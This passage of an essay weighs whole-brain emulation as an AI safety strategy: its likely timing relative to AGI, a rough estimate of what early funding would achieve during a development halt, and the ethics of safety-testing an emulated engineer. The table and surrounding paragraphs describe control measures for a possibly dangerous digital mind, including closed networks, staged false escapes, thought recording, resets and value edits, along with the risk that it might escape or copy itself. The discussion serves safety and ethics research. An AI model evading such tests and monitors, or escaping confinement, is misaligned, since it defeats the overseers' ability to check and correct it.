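All of this assumes that emulations could come before AGI, which looks unlikely without a long halt to AI development. They might still help if they arrived soon after AGI, while people were deciding how to use it. The memo allows 3 to 12 months to work out the update rules with AI's help, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human. The whole process would take about six months if nearly everything worked the first time, and could easily take more than a year. By then the emulated engineer would be competing with AI systems that do the same work for a tiny fraction of her running cost.

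She would have to be valued for something other than her labour, such as being a particular person whom others trust. The memo casts doubt on that too, because small errors in the update rules could produce somebody who was "effectively drunk or insane", and researchers can examine and test language models more closely than they can examine people. Another suggestion is that AI developers could study an emulation as a working example of human values. The memo argues that language models already contain a great deal of information about what people value, and that researchers can interview living people without having to kill them to make an emulation.

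These objections are strong as long as AI development continues. They are weaker if governments halt it, because the engineer would then have no cheaper rival and nobody would need to hurry. The memo accepts this as the best case for emulation, and estimates what $100 million spent now would contribute to it. The money might bring emulations forward by d = 0.3 months, out of a building time of T = 12 months. If the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the money makes the difference only when the halt lasts just long enough:

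chance that the money matters ≈ h × d × e^(−h × T)

Here e is the constant 2.718. A very stable halt, with a tiny h, lasts until emulations arrive anyway, while a very unstable one collapses before they are ready. The chance peaks when h is one in twelve, at 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 per cent. The memo lowers this to 0.3 per cent because the timing probably won't be ideal. It then multiplies by a 1 per cent chance that emulations prove useful and such a halt happens, and by a 10-percentage-point drop in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrive in time, which gives about three in a million.

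Most of those numbers are guesses, and the answer concerns only the value of spending money in advance. The twelve-month building time is a bigger problem because it assumes that an AGI does much of the work. If governments stopped AI development before anyone had AGI, human scientists would have to build emulations with weaker tools, which could take decades. If governments stopped it afterwards, they would have to let the AGI work on brains while preventing anyone from using it to build a better AGI. Either halt would be hard to arrange, though the second could be much shorter.

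### What safety testing would do to the engineer

Some of the safety advantages of emulation come from what an owner could do to an emulated person. The owner could restart and retest her, or give her a narrow role in a larger system whose behaviour was predictable even if hers wasn't. Salamon illustrates the idea with a picture of the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching, and concedes that moral objections might rule it out.

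Bradley and Saad present those objections through a story. In 2080, after a long ban on more advanced AI, a company creates an emulation called Emma. It puts her through staged disasters, lets her believe she has escaped, erases her memory whenever she chooses badly, and adjusts her brain until the bad choices stop. The company tests her many copies for billions of subjective years in total, then sells her, with special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

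Emma combines scans of thousands of volunteers, so she isn't a copy of any one person. The same measures are easier to judge when they are applied to someone who has a name and a sister.

| What the laboratory does to the engineer | Why it seems necessary | The wrong it may commit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her on a closed network | She might escape or copy herself | Imprisoning an innocent person |
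| Stages a false escape | It needs to know what she would do if free | Deceiving her about her whole life |
| Records her thoughts | She might be plotting | Surveillance that no prisoner has ever faced |
| Resets or deletes her | Her plans and values might change | Destroying a person, or part of her life |
| Edits her values | She wants something dangerous | Brainwashing |
| Blocks her from improving herself | She might become too powerful | Stunting her abilities |

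Bradley and Saad also list wrongful creation, the infliction of suffering, unpaid work and the denial of any political voice. They argue that a developer would have to avoid or justify all ten wrongs, as well as any that nobody has thought of yet. They don't claim that this is impossible, but they conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such beings and that developers should wait until they have answers. The argument holds if there is a real chance that the engineer has interests of her own, even without proof that she is conscious.

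Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether grief would make her dangerous. It tells her that her sister has died and watches what she does. Then it resets her and breaks the news again, with a different cause of death. After 500 rounds she remembers none of it, but if she is conscious, she has learned of her sister's death 500 times. Most people would call this torture if somebody did it to a living woman, using a drug to erase her memory after each round.

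The laboratory might offer her a very happy life in exchange. Bradley and Saad answer that companies probably wouldn't pay for one, much as most shoppers buy the cheaper meat. A benefit also doesn't generally cancel a wrong. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that having once supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle him to punch her in the nose. A happy life for the final version also wouldn't help the copies the laboratory had already deleted.

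Developers might instead make Emma want to be tested. Bradley and Saad reply that developers can't give her this wish from the start, because they have to shape her values through the process that needs justifying. Nor can developers get her consent beforehand, since she doesn't exist until the project has begun.

The engineer existed before the scan, so this objection is weaker in her case. She could agree in writing beforehand to be watched, confined for a while and sometimes misled, as volunteers in drug trials agree not to know whether they are taking the drug. But those volunteers can leave, whereas a copy who changed her mind could leave only if the laboratory let her. During the most important tests, she also mustn't know that she is being tested. An agreement from a version whose values the laboratory had already edited would count for very little.

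A developer could also argue that mistreating a few emulations is better than risking everybody's lives. Bradley and Saad are suspicious of this argument because people have often excused atrocities by pointing to a greater good. They add that every developer can claim a less scrupulous rival would otherwise win, and that making this excuse helps create the race that developers blame. A company also cannot easily plead self-defence against a danger it chose to create.

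They are right to put the burden on the developer, but some measures seem easier to justify than others. Health authorities sometimes quarantine innocent people, and most of us accept this if the danger is real, the confinement is short and someone explains the reason. Confining the engineer during her first months might be justified on similar grounds if she agreed beforehand and could call her sister regularly, but staging her sister's death 500 times would not be.

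A laboratory that gave up the cruellest tests would know less about how an emulated person would behave with real power. Supporters of emulation therefore can't claim the safety benefits of the full testing programme and also promise to treat emulated people decently. Software AGI raises the same problem if it has interests of its own, and Bradley and Saad extend their argument to the successors of today's language models. But it is less certain that those systems can suffer, so anyone who wants to avoid wronging digital minds has a reason not to begin with emulations, which are the most likely to feel what happens to them.

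### What each side would have to show

The objections that emulation would come too late and that its research would spill over into AI are strongest under different conditions. If AI companies continue as they are, emulation research will probably have produced little by the time AGI arrives, so it will be too late to help but will also have done little to speed AI up. A long halt to AI development would give emulation time to matter but worsen the spillover. With ordinary AI research banned, the study of how brains learn could become the main remaining source of ideas for building AGI, and regulators would find it hard to distinguish brain scientists from AI developers posing as them.

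Supporters would therefore have to show that a halt could last long enough for emulations to be built with only the AI tools it allowed. They would also need a way to keep AI developers from getting what they learned about how the brain learns until the emulations were finished, or evidence that it would be of no use to those developers.

Opponents who argue that emulation research would spill over into AI need to show that AI developers can use its partial results. Researchers already have a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and if someone used it to build a better AI system, that would be good evidence for the opponents' argument. A failure to build one would be weaker evidence against it, because the map shows how the cells are connected but not how they learn.
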